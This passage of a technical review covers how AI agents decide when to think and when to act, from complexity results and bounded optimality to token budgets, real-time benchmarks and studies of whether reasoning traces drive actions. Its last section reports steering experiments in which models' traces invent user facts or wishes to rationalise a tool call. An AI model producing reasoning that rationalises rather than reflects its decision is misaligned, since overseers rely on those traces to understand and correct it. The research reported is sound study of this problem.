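The second problem is to choose which options to investigate before picking one. In the paper's example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig, and it has time for only some of its tests. The best policy is to test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. This problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as NP-complete problems, even when the agent can examine each option only once and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

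In the third problem, a robot faces a gap in the floor that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and a wrong guess will destroy it. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because no other test could identify the gap by itself. If it has time for two, it should first drop something into the gap and listen. The best first test depends on how many will follow, so a rule that looks only one step ahead would start with the wrong test when there is time for two. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory bounded by a power of the problem's size.

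These theorems are about finding exact answers in the hardest cases, so they don't rule out approximations or easy special cases. Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend the theorems as an argument against reasoning about reasoning. The theorems also don't cover agents that can think for as long as they like but lose some utility with each step, a case Conitzer and Sandholm left for later work.

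### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by requiring the agent's program to be optimal, rather than its actions or its deliberation. Perfect rationality requires the best action every time, which no real chess computer can manage because it can't find the best move before its clock runs out. Type II rationality requires the best deliberation before each action, but finding that also takes time. An agent meets their standard, *bounded optimality*, if its program is the best one its machine can run.

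Formally, let M be the machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and E the set of environments the agent may meet, with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected value of running program l on M in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M.

V reflects everything that happens while the program runs, including the time it spends deciding whether to think. A program that spends too long on that decision scores worse, so no separate theory of how to decide is needed.

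The table compares four programs for choosing between A and B on a machine that can take two 60% steps, each costing 0.1.

| Program | Average payoff | Average cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 5.00 | 0 | 5.000 |
| Take one step, then act | 5.00 | 0.100 | 4.900 |
| Take two steps, then act | 5.24 | 0.200 | 5.040 |
| Take a second step only if the first favours B | 5.24 | 0.148 | 5.092 |

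The last program is the best. It follows a fixed rule that somebody else worked out, and it doesn't calculate the value of computation.

Russell and Subramanian prove which program is best for some simple machines, such as a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. The sorter has several recognition procedures, each with a known running time t and an average quality q. If each second lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest q − ct. Running another one first would take more time without improving the result, because the machine follows the best recommendation it has.

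For harder tasks, the definition specifies the best program but gives no way to find it. Russell and Subramanian's chess computer has 8 megabytes of memory, which is 2²⁶ bits, so the number of programs it can hold has about 20 million digits. At least one of them plays best under tournament conditions, but nobody knows which. Bounded optimality moves the hard search for that program from the agent to the designer. This helps when an agent makes many decisions, since the designer has to search only once. The result will be only as good as the designer's guess about the environments in E.

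Training a language model to decide when to think is a crude version of this search. The trained model decides by habit, without solving a metalevel MDP before each action. If training goes well, that habit works on average for tasks like those it trained on.

### How often should a language agent plan?

*Learning When to Plan*, by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, applies this reasoning to language-model agents that keep a written plan. At each turn, the agent either writes a new plan or continues with the old one. The benefit of a new plan is the *planning advantage*:

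A_plan = E[V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan)],

where c is the agent's context and V is the expected future reward if the agent acts on that context and plan. The expectation is over the plans the model might write. If the old plan would bring a reward of 6 and new plans would average 6.5, the planning advantage is 0.5. It tends to grow as the old plan goes out of date, particularly after a surprise.

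The cost has three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

C_tokens is proportional to the length of the plan. C_latency is the cost of delay, which is effectively zero in Paglieri and colleagues' experiments because the games wait for the agent. C_noise is the cost of instability. Paglieri and colleagues model it as k · f · (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and k is a constant. If plan quality is 0.6, C_noise is 0.4k for an agent that plans at every step and 0.1k for one that plans at every fourth step.

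The agent never calculates these quantities, and the formula for noise is an illustration that Paglieri and colleagues didn't fit to data. Subtracting C_noise also partly double-counts a loss that is already in the planning advantage, because a new plan that makes the agent turn back for no reason lowers expected future reward.

Still, instability is an important addition to the classical theory. A perfect reasoner can ignore a useless thought, so thinking can hurt it only by using time and compute. But a language model that has just written a bad plan will probably follow it, so thinking can also make its actions worse.

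Paglieri and colleagues first tested this with Llama 3.3 70B, without training it further. In Crafter, a Minecraft-style survival game with 22 achievements, the agent scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps, and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning every four steps took about 21 times as many tokens as never planning, and planning at every step took about 69 times as many for almost no improvement in score.

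A second game, in which the agent looks for a target in a network and sees only the nearby part, gives a clue to the cause. The agent that planned at every step backtracked to the place it had just left more often than any other agent, though the one that never planned also backtracked a lot. Occasional planning seems to help an agent keep going in one direction, while constant planning seems to make it change direction. Long plans also fill up the context, which may distract the model from what matters, so instability may not be the whole explanation.

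The best planning frequency depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network game when it never planned or planned about once at the start, perhaps because the game was easy enough for it without plans. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. These results fit the general formula that planning should stop when it no longer brings a net benefit, but they count against the paper's stronger claim that every task has an intermediate frequency that clearly beats both extremes.

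### Training an agent to choose when to plan

When told to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either at every step or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games played by the larger model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. It then trained with reinforcement learning in Crafter. Some comparison agents trained on the same actions with the plans removed, and others skipped the imitation stage.

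| Training of the 8B model | Planning | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| Imitation only | Agent chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Agent chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Both | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Both | Agent chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

After both training stages, the agent that chose when to plan did much better than the one that never planned. It also scored slightly higher than the untrained 70B model's best result, with 85% fewer tokens, though this is less impressive because only the smaller model had trained on the game. Without the imitation stage, being free to plan made the agent perform worse and use far more tokens. This agrees with Hanna and Corrado's argument that an agent can learn to think from reward alone only if it already has useful behaviors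 for its thoughts to trigger.

A third model judged how each plan turned out. After both stages of training, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and dropped another 41% for a good reason, such as the appearance of a monster. It neither completed the remaining 39% nor had good reason to replace them. Better plans would help a lot, since the same agent could finish the game by collecting a diamond when people wrote the plans, which it never did on its own.

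In early runs, Paglieri and colleagues penalized frequent planning along with invalid actions and overlong responses, and the agents often stopped planning entirely. When the researchers removed these penalties for the main runs, the agents still learned to plan less often and more briefly, presumably because that improved their scores. In a separate test, penalties of 0.001 and 0.005 per token reduced planning further and hardly changed the score. Perhaps by then the agent no longer needed many of its written plans, much as Hanna and Corrado's agent in the row of ten states eventually stopped using thoughts.

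### A token budget and its price

An engineer can also limit the total amount of thinking. In the Auton framework, Cao and colleagues give an agent a token budget B for each task or session. Their sample file for an agent that reviews code sets it at 50,000 tokens. The agent's policy should maximize its expected reward J while its token cost C stays at or below B. They write the problem as

L = J − λ(C − B),

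where λ is at least 0. At the optimum, λ is the *shadow price* of a token, which is how much the reward would rise if the budget grew by one token. If the best policy doesn't use the whole budget, λ is 0, because a larger budget wouldn't help.

In the example with A and B, suppose the budget allows one 80% step. A second step would raise the average payoff from 6 to 6.16, so the shadow price is 0.16 per step. This price follows from the budget, whereas Paglieri and colleagues' formula fixes a price and lets the amount of planning vary. An agent that knew the shadow price could use it as the cost of a step when calculating the value of computation.

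Cao and colleagues also state that λ is above zero whenever the agent uses its whole budget, but this doesn't follow. If the budget allowed only one step and that step were perfectly accurate, the agent would use its whole budget, but a second step would add nothing, so λ would be zero.

In the proposed runtime, a "Budget Controller" keeps the effective price near zero while the agent's spending is low relative to its progress, then raises it as spending approaches B. The agent can explore several lines of reasoning early on but has to be brief later. This is sensible when a lot of work remains and few tokens are left, but an agent's most dangerous action may come last. The records agent reads and drafts first and deletes at the end, so a price that depends on spending alone would discourage checking just before the deletion. It would be safer to reserve part of the budget for that check.

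### Effort settings in deployed models

Some providers have moved away from fixed thinking budgets. Anthropic has deprecated the option to set a maximum number of thinking tokens on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview reject it with an error. Developers choose an effort level instead, and the model decides whether and how much to think about each request. At the default level, "high", it almost always thinks. At lower levels, it may skip thinking on simpler problems.

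Developers can also use the prompt to ask for less thinking. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns that this may reduce quality on tasks that benefit from reasoning. It recommends lowering the effort level first, because a prompt's effect depends on its wording. Paglieri and colleagues had a similar problem with prompts.

More reasoning effort doesn't always produce better answers. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares effort levels across eight models and four benchmarks. Higher effort often raised the overall success rate, but agents also failed some tasks that they had solved at lower effort. On simple tasks that every level solved, higher effort cost much more without improving the result. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money, because agents then took more steps, and the model had to process the growing context again at each one. These results fit the finding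 of Cuadron and colleagues that an agent can think too much, but they also mean that thinking tokens are a poor measure of an agent's total cost.

Extra reasoning is especially poor value when the agent lacks a fact it needs. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models on 85 visual tasks, such as counting objects in an image. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from none to the highest level multiplied the cost per task by nearly 100, and the model solved 9 tasks instead of 2. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, more effort multiplied the cost by 31 without improving accuracy. The models had failed to find the right evidence in the image, and reasoning longer about the wrong evidence helped little.

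*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for choices that arise partway through long tasks. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. With about 1,000 responses for each model at each setting, changes this small could be chance. Both models wrote the most reasoning about choices whose consequences lay furthest ahead, and they were least accurate on those choices. They seem to have recognized which choices were hard, but the evidence needed to settle them appeared only later in the task. A model that thinks longer whenever it is unsure will therefore think longest about some questions that thinking can't answer.

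If a reliable check is available, an agent can try the lowest effort first and raise it only after a failure. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, this strategy matched or beat constant top effort for every model on every benchmark. Its median cost was lower on three of the four benchmarks, the three covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science and software repair. Suppose low effort costs 1 and solves 70% of tasks, while top effort costs 10. Starting low then costs 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, compared with 10 for always using top effort. If low effort solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, starting low would cost more than using top effort from the start.

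The strategy suits a programmer's agent, which can run the tests after each attempt. The records agent would have to make each attempt on a copy of the table, because a deletion may be permanent.

Without such a check, an agent has to judge from the reasoning itself when to stop. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, trained a small program to read an agent's reasoning as it is written and decide when the agent should act. They cut recorded traces short at various points and noted whether the agent would already choose the action it chose after its full reasoning. If it would, the remaining tokens were useless for that decision. In an online shopping test and a set of simulated science tasks, the stopping program achieved a higher success rate than most fixed budgets and used fewer tokens than full reasoning. However, the training treats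 the agent's final action as correct even when further reasoning led it to replace a good action with a bad one.

In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the agent explicitly decides what to think about next based on earlier results, and this decision takes computation too. On four benchmarks with three frontier models, the agent did better than direct control of the work in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, and it kept improving over ranges where direct control often levelled off. So a rough decision about what to think about can be worth the computation it takes, despite the regress of thinking about what to think about. Part of the gain may come from more thinking, because the agent also used more of its budget.

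## What happens when the world changes while the agent thinks?

The earlier calculations of the value of computation assumed a known penalty for each step of thinking. When the environment keeps changing, that penalty can't be known in advance, because it depends on what happens while the agent thinks. The Auton rule that an internal step leaves the environment state unchanged holds only if the environment stays still during that step, and Hanna and Corrado's thought MDP makes the same assumption. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres for every second its planner runs. An agent that thinks in such an environment is in effect choosing to do nothing for a while, and that choice can turn out well or badly like any other.

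### Thinking as an action that does nothing

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov, Kamar and Horvitz, builds this choice into an MDP. Its examples include a Mars rover that plans while a sandstorm approaches and a drone that gravity pulls down while it thinks. The paper gives the agent a *no-operation* action, NOP, and lets it plan only while it takes that action. Depending on the problem, NOP may leave the agent where it is or let a tidal wave carry it somewhere else.

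The state in this model is a pair (s, χ), where s is the environment state and χ is the exact condition of the planning program at that moment. The agent has two options. It can take the action that the program currently recommends for s, which leaves χ alone, or it can take NOP, which advances the program by one instruction while the environment moves:

P(s′, χ′ | s, χ, NOP) = T(s′ | s, NOP) · T_B(χ′ | χ).

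T describes the environment and T_B describes the planning program B. The Auton rule is the special case in which the state stays the same during NOP, so T(s′ | s, NOP) equals 1 for s′ = s. The cost of NOP can also differ from state to state, so an hour of planning can have a higher cost for the rover when the storm is near.

Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best mixture of thinking and acting takes at most polynomially longer than running B on the original problem to the end. They also prove that the task is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. These results are milder than Conitzer and Sandholm's, probably because this agent decides when to think but not what to think about.

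An agent with limited time can't use the method in the proof, though. The method runs B to completion and records every condition B passes through, so the agent would have solved the whole problem before deciding whether to think about it. The agent would also need to know in advance how B will progress. Lin and colleagues therefore use rough estimates.

Lin and colleagues tested these programs on a 100-by-100 grid with winds. In one version, the wind moved the agent whenever it thought, and in most places blew it away from the goal. Planning for one to three cycles at the start and then acting was close to the best possible. The program that estimated the value of computation at every step did well in many runs, but sometimes the wind took it to an unfamiliar square, where it had to think again and drifted further. It did much better when they added a wind along the top row that blew towards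 the goal, because it could then recover from thinking too long.

### The synchronous loop and the real-time loop

Researchers who train agents in simulators often avoid this problem by pausing the simulator while the agent chooses an action. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) instead gives the agent exactly one time step to choose. The previous action takes effect during that step, so each new action takes effect one step after the state the agent saw. The agent therefore needs to know which action is already under way, so Ramstedt and Pal add that action to the state. They prove that the result is again an ordinary MDP, equivalent to one with a constant one-step delay.

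A constant delay thus fits easily into the standard theory, but a language-model agent's delay grows with every token it writes. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual loop for such agents with one in which the environment doesn't wait.

| | Synchronous loop | Real-time loop |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a step | The agent receives the current state and begins to reason | The agent receives the current state and begins or continues to reason |
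| During the step | The environment waits until the agent has chosen an action | The environment waits for a fixed interval Δ |
| End of the step | The environment applies the action and changes | The environment applies the action if it is ready, or a null action if it isn't, and changes |

Δ is measured in tokens, so a smaller Δ means more time pressure. If Δ is longer than any trace the agent writes, the two loops behave the same way.

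Suppose the agent writes a trace of 350 tokens, including the action at the end, and the environment updates every 100 tokens. At tokens 100, 200 and 300 no action is ready, so the environment applies a null action each time and moves from s₀ to s₃. The agent finishes at token 350, and the environment applies its action at token 400. If the agent has seen nothing new since s₀, it chose that action for a state that is three updates old. If the environment updates every Δ tokens, a trace of n tokens causes ⌈n/Δ⌉ − 1 null actions, where the brackets mean rounding up.

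In a game where a frog has to cross a road, this delay can be fatal. Suppose a car in the next row is four squares to the left of the frog and moves one square right at each update. If the frog stepped forward at once, the car would still be three squares away. After three null actions, the same step puts the frog and the car on the same square.

Whether a longer trace is worth writing depends on how quickly its conclusion goes out of date. Suppose a quick answer is right 60% of the time and arrives before the next update, while a long trace is right 90% of the time but arrives after three updates. If each update has a probability h of making the chosen action permanently wrong, the long trace succeeds with probability 0.9(1 − h)³. It beats the quick answer only if h is below about 13%.

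### Two threads in three games

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off in three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it eats apples that vanish after a while, and each apple makes the snake longer and easier to trap. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a partner that follows a script. Each game advances after a set number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. If the agent has no action ready, it defaults to keeping the same direction in Freeway and Snake and to standing still in Overcooked.

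Token counts can stand for time because a language model generates tokens at a fairly steady speed. On DeepSeek's own service, Wen and colleagues found that each token took about 0.047 seconds and that running time rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of tokens.

The study compared three agents. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long reasoning trace, and acted at every update. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, reasoned for as long as it needed, and then issued several actions in a row. The third agent, AgileThinker, ran both models at once in two threads. The planning thread reasoned without interruption about the state it started from. Towards the end of each interval, the reactive thread read the latest state and whatever the planning thread had written so far, then chose an action.

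Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the games. With an update every 8,000 tokens, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games went from easy to hard, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. At medium difficulty, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the interval between updates shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. In one game of Snake, the planning agent hit a wall because the snake had moved forward while the agent was still working out a route from the old position.

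The scores for each game at medium difficulty are less uniform than the averages.

| Game | Tokens per update | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 32,000 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Freeway | 4,000 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Snake | 32,000 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Snake | 4,000 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Overcooked | 32,000 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Overcooked | 4,000 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

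In Snake, the planning agent did better than AgileThinker when time was plentiful, and the reactive agent did slightly better than AgileThinker when time was short. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, the reactive agent also beat AgileThinker in hard games of Freeway and Overcooked at 4,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues' claim that AgileThinker consistently outperforms both agents is therefore too strong. AgileThinker is better described as a compromise that rarely fails completely.

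AgileThinker's performance also depends on how much of each interval its reactive thread gets. With 500 tokens, that thread didn't have enough room to use the plan, and scores were low. The best amount was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

### Training with the clock running

Wen and colleagues took existing models and arranged them in different ways. Schneider and colleagues instead train one model to decide for itself when to stop reasoning. They started with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and used reinforcement learning on versions of Frogger, the road-crossing game, and Snake. Their method, *real-time reasoning training*, changes ordinary training in three ways:

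- The agent practises in the real-time loop, so a trace that runs too long leads to null actions and whatever follows from them.
- New states enter the agent's context while it is still reasoning. In the 350-token example, the agent would see s₃ after 300 tokens and could change its mind in the last 50.
- Time pressure rises gradually. Training begins with 1,600 tokens per update, and the interval shrinks by the same proportion after every 40 of the 640 training steps. To end at 50 tokens, it has to shrink by about a fifth each time.

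Schneider and colleagues added these changes one at a time in Snake. The table shows the share of the available reward the agent earned on the kinds of task it had practised and on a new one, where it had to eat numbered food in the right order.

| Task | Tokens per update | Synchronous | + real-time practice | + new states during reasoning | + gradual time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 200 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
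| Practised | 100 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Practised | 50 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| New | 200 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| New | 100 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| New | 50 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Practice in the real-time loop made the largest difference overall. Seeing new states helped mostly at 200 tokens, perhaps because shorter gaps between updates leave an agent little time to reconsider. Gradual pressure helped a lot on practised tasks at the faster speeds but hardly at all on the new task at 50 tokens. Since Schneider and colleagues added it last, the table doesn't show how much it would help without the other two changes.

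The experiments compared the full method with four other agents built on the same model. The first was trained only in the synchronous loop, and the second was trained to give actions with no reasoning. The third, S1, was trained with a hard limit that forced it to answer before every update. The fourth was AgileThinker, with the synchronous agent as its starting model.

As the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50, the synchronous agent lost at least 97% of its reward on every task. The full method lost 18% on practised tasks and 31% on new ones, while S1 lost 43% and 54%. AgileThinker lost 60% and 52%, from a lower starting reward. Averaged over all speeds, it earned only 18% of the reward on new tasks, the same as the synchronous agent. A little reasoning remained useful even at 50 tokens, where the full method and S1 did at least as well as the agent that never reasoned.

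How the agents failed explains much of the difference. Schneider and colleagues define a *real-time error* as a failure because the environment changed before the agent acted, and a *logic error* as a failure caused by a bad action. They counted both on a new Frogger task, crossing the road and coming back. At 50 tokens per update, the synchronous agent made a real-time error in every game, because a car hit the frog while the agent was still thinking. S1 made no real-time errors, but it lost 76% of its games to logic errors and won only 24%. The full method lost 19% of its games to real-time errors and 12% to logic errors, and won 69%. At 400 tokens, where S1's limit was generous, S1 won slightly more often than the full method.

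### Why the two studies rate AgileThinker differently

The token budgets are the most obvious difference. Wen and colleagues allowed 4,000 to 32,000 tokens per update, 80 times as many as the 50 to 400 that Schneider and colleagues allowed. In Wen and colleagues' own tests, AgileThinker scored poorly when its reactive thread got 500 tokens. Even Schneider and colleagues' slowest setting gave that thread fewer.

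The budgets aren't directly comparable, however, because the small model wrote much shorter traces than DeepSeek-R1. It won about half its Frogger games at 400 tokens per update even in its synchronous form, so many of its traces must have fitted within that limit. Relative to trace length, the two ranges of time pressure probably overlap, so the difference in model size may matter more. AgileThinker's reactive thread has to read an unfinished plan for an old state and work out which parts still apply, and a 4-billion-parameter model may be bad at this without training for it.

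Schneider and colleagues also built AgileThinker from a model that had trained only in games that paused while it thought, then compared it with agents that had trained against the clock. In Wen and colleagues' study, none of the agents had trained on the games, so AgileThinker had no such disadvantage. Their study is evidence that two threads help when nobody can retrain the models. Schneider and colleagues' study is evidence that training against the clock can help more than adding a second thread to an agent without that training. Neither study trained the two threads together under time pressure, so the best version of AgileThinker remains untested.

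### From small games to websites, robots and markets

"Real time" in these games can be very slow. When Wen and colleagues replaced the token count with an ordinary clock, they set the games to update every six minutes. AgileThinker still beat both other agents in all three games, but real traffic changes much faster than that.

In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on live computer use, with 30 imitation web tasks, such as booking a cinema seat before it goes, and 20 games. The best model completed 44% of the tasks when the environment kept running during inference. Tang and colleagues also ran six of the models with the environment paused, and again with a token clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens. Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort completed 70% of the tasks with the environment paused, 30% on the token clock and 14% in real time. Gemini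 3.8 Flash completed 70%, 34% and 24%. The problem that Wen and Schneider found in small games therefore also appears on websites and with much stronger models. A token clock can understate the problem, because the real delay also depends on how fast the provider's servers run.

On the token clock, more reasoning effort lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi-K3's from 24% to 36%. An agent could also miss a deadline it knew about. In one board game, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move but kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5. Timing errors, which include acting too soon and missing a change on the screen, made up only 41% of the failures in real time. Many of the other failures were unfinished attempts or came from trouble operating the interface.

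*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) isolated the effect of speed more directly by slowing down the same 100 small visual games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 9% at normal speed, 17% at a quarter speed, 48% at a sixteenth, 57% at a sixty-fourth, and 75% with the game paused. At normal speed, reasoning effort made little difference, as Astra solved 8% at low effort and 9% at its highest. The games were meant to test real-time action, and the agents that built and checked them removed shortcuts such as a brake that stops the moving parts. The 9% is therefore not an estimate of how Astra would do on ordinary websites.

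Astra's success rate rose from 9% to 31% when Aggarwal and Welleck let it write and run code. In one game, it had to type a code on a keyboard whose keys kept moving, so it wrote a script that found each key in a screenshot and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Like AgileThinker, this approach combines slow reasoning with a fast process that uses the current state. It works only if the agent can specify in advance what the fast process should do. When Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write programs to play their games, the programs did well in Freeway, where a simple search finds a route, but poorly in Snake.

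The general point from the games applies to robots better than the specific numbers do. Ramstedt and Pal found that a standard learning algorithm did worse on simulated robots when each action arrived one step late, so the harm from delay isn't limited to language models or grids. A null action is also riskier for a robot, which may keep moving or fall over while it thinks. According to Aggarwal and Welleck, robotics researchers handle delay by planning while the robot moves or by predicting the state in which an action will take effect. Schneider and colleagues' method requires slowing the world down during training, which they acknowledge is impossible in the physical world. A robot could train that way in a simulator, but they tested only one small model in flat games with a handful of possible moves.

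The evidence is weakest for markets, where other traders can profit from an agent's delay. If an agent has offered to sell shares at a certain price and is still thinking when good news arrives, a faster trader can buy them at the old price. The cars in Frogger don't respond to the frog, and the partner in Overcooked picks its tasks at random, so neither game tests this. Tang and colleagues include a live auction, but it is a single task on an imitation website.

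## Does the written reasoning decide the action?

An agent can reason before it acts and still take the action it would have taken without reasoning. The Auton framework's two-part policy allows this, because it ensures only that the reasoning trace z comes before the action a. If π(a | m, z) = π(a | m) for every trace, where m is the memory context, the trace has no effect on the action. If the records agent worked this way, training it to write better reasoning would not improve its deletions.

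### Prediction and intervention

Researchers have two ways to test whether the written reasoning decides the action. In a prediction test, they record the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer, after it has read the request but before it writes any reasoning. They then train a simple classifier, or *probe*, to predict the eventual action from those numbers. In an intervention test, they change the written reasoning or the activations and see whether the action changes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) makes both kinds of change to an agent in a grid world.

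Prediction can't settle the matter by itself. Suppose the agent always does what its trace concludes, and that 99% of the traces it might write for a certain request conclude that it should run the query. Then

π(run | m) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

A good probe could predict this action almost every time before the reasoning began, even though the trace determines the action every time. Similarly, anyone who knows that 17 × 3 is 51 can predict what a calculator will display, but the calculator still has to do the multiplication.

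Intervening on the trace provides more evidence. A language model chooses its action using only the memory context and the trace. With the memory context fixed, only chance determines which trace the model writes, so if different traces lead to different actions, the traces are responsible. Ordinary sampling may seldom produce a trace with a different conclusion (one time in a hundred in this example), so researchers often supply one themselves.

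### A decision that shows up early

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to a single decision, whether to call a tool. They studied two open models trained to reason, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Their main benchmark, When2Call, has 3,652 multiple-choice examples in which a model should call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that it can't help. They built a second benchmark from parts of BFCL, a test of tool use, by mixing simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that no available tool can.

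Each probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and turns it into a probability that the model will call a tool. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher probability to a random example with a tool call than to a random one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Before the models wrote any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. About 5% of the way through the trace, the score dropped, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time, and the final prediction almost always matched what the model did.

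For the intervention, Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations from just before the reasoning, separately for examples where the model went on to call a tool and examples where it didn't. The difference between the two averages is a *steering vector*. Adding a multiple of it to the activations at one layer pushes the model towards a tool call, and subtracting it pushes the model away. They tested each direction on 100 new examples. The table shows how often the strongest push changed the decision. GLM-Z1-9B had no non-reasoning mode in their set-up.

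| Model | Benchmark | Reasoning | Suppressed a call | Induced a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | On | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | Off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | On | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | Off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | On | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | On | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives a range of 7% to 79% for changed decisions, but some weaker pushes changed only 2% to 6%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none, so disturbing the network isn't enough by itself to produce the effect.

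The reasoning traces changed to fit the action that steering favored. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the playback volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play songs. With steering, its trace still mentioned the mismatch between the request and the tool, but concluded that the user must want the volume function, and the model set the volume to 100.

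Two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered responses with the originals and sorted the differences into six categories. Both judges put 58 of Qwen3-4B's induced calls on When2Call in the same category. In 53 of these, the trace invented facts or wishes of the user to support the call, and in the other 5 it admitted an obstacle and then dismissed it. (The paper compares the judges' agreement with a chance of 1 in 36, but two judges who pick among six categories at random agree 1 time in 6. They actually agreed on 62% to 93% of examples, so the correction matters little.)

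Of the 27 suppressed calls that both judges classified alike for the same model and benchmark, 18 mainly showed longer hesitation and only 7 a fluent argument for the new decision. In one trace, the model hesitated over whether "Pleasanton" needed a state name after it, and ended by asking the user for more details instead of searching for a hair salon. Esakkiraja and colleagues describe the traces as often rationalising the flipped decision, which fits the induced calls better than the suppressed ones.

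### What the steering leaves open

These results are good evidence that an agent is inclined towards or away from a tool call before it reasons, and that this inclination influences the action. They are weaker evidence that the reasoning is unnecessary.

The probe's readings agreed in just over 80% of cases, so in almost a fifth the reading changed while the model reasoned. Some of these changes will be probe errors, and others will be real changes in the model's decision. The 80% also looks less impressive compared with chance. A tool call is the right response in about 57% of When2Call examples, and two unrelated readings that each came out as "call" 57% of the time would agree 51% of the time.

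Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The intervention therefore affected the trace as well as any earlier decision. A cleaner test would apply the vector only before the first reasoning token.

Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned. The strongest push suppressed 49% of its When2Call decisions with reasoning and 18% without. This difference would be hard to explain if the trace did nothing. Perhaps the steered model writes an argument for the action it is being pushed towards and then follows that argument. The "Baby Shark" trace could then be both a rationalisation and a cause of the call. But a longer trace also gives the vector more tokens to act on, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

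The steering experiments covered only two small models and a choice between two outcomes. Probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, also found an early signal, but their early readings agreed with the final one less often than in the two main models. Esakkiraja and colleagues didn't steer GPT-OSS-20B because its architecture needs a different technique.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar vector in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off. They wrote pairs of programming requests that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. Adding the average difference in activations between the two kinds of request, at one layer and one position, made the model call a tool on all the new "discuss" requests. Subtracting it stopped all the calls on the "write"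 requests.

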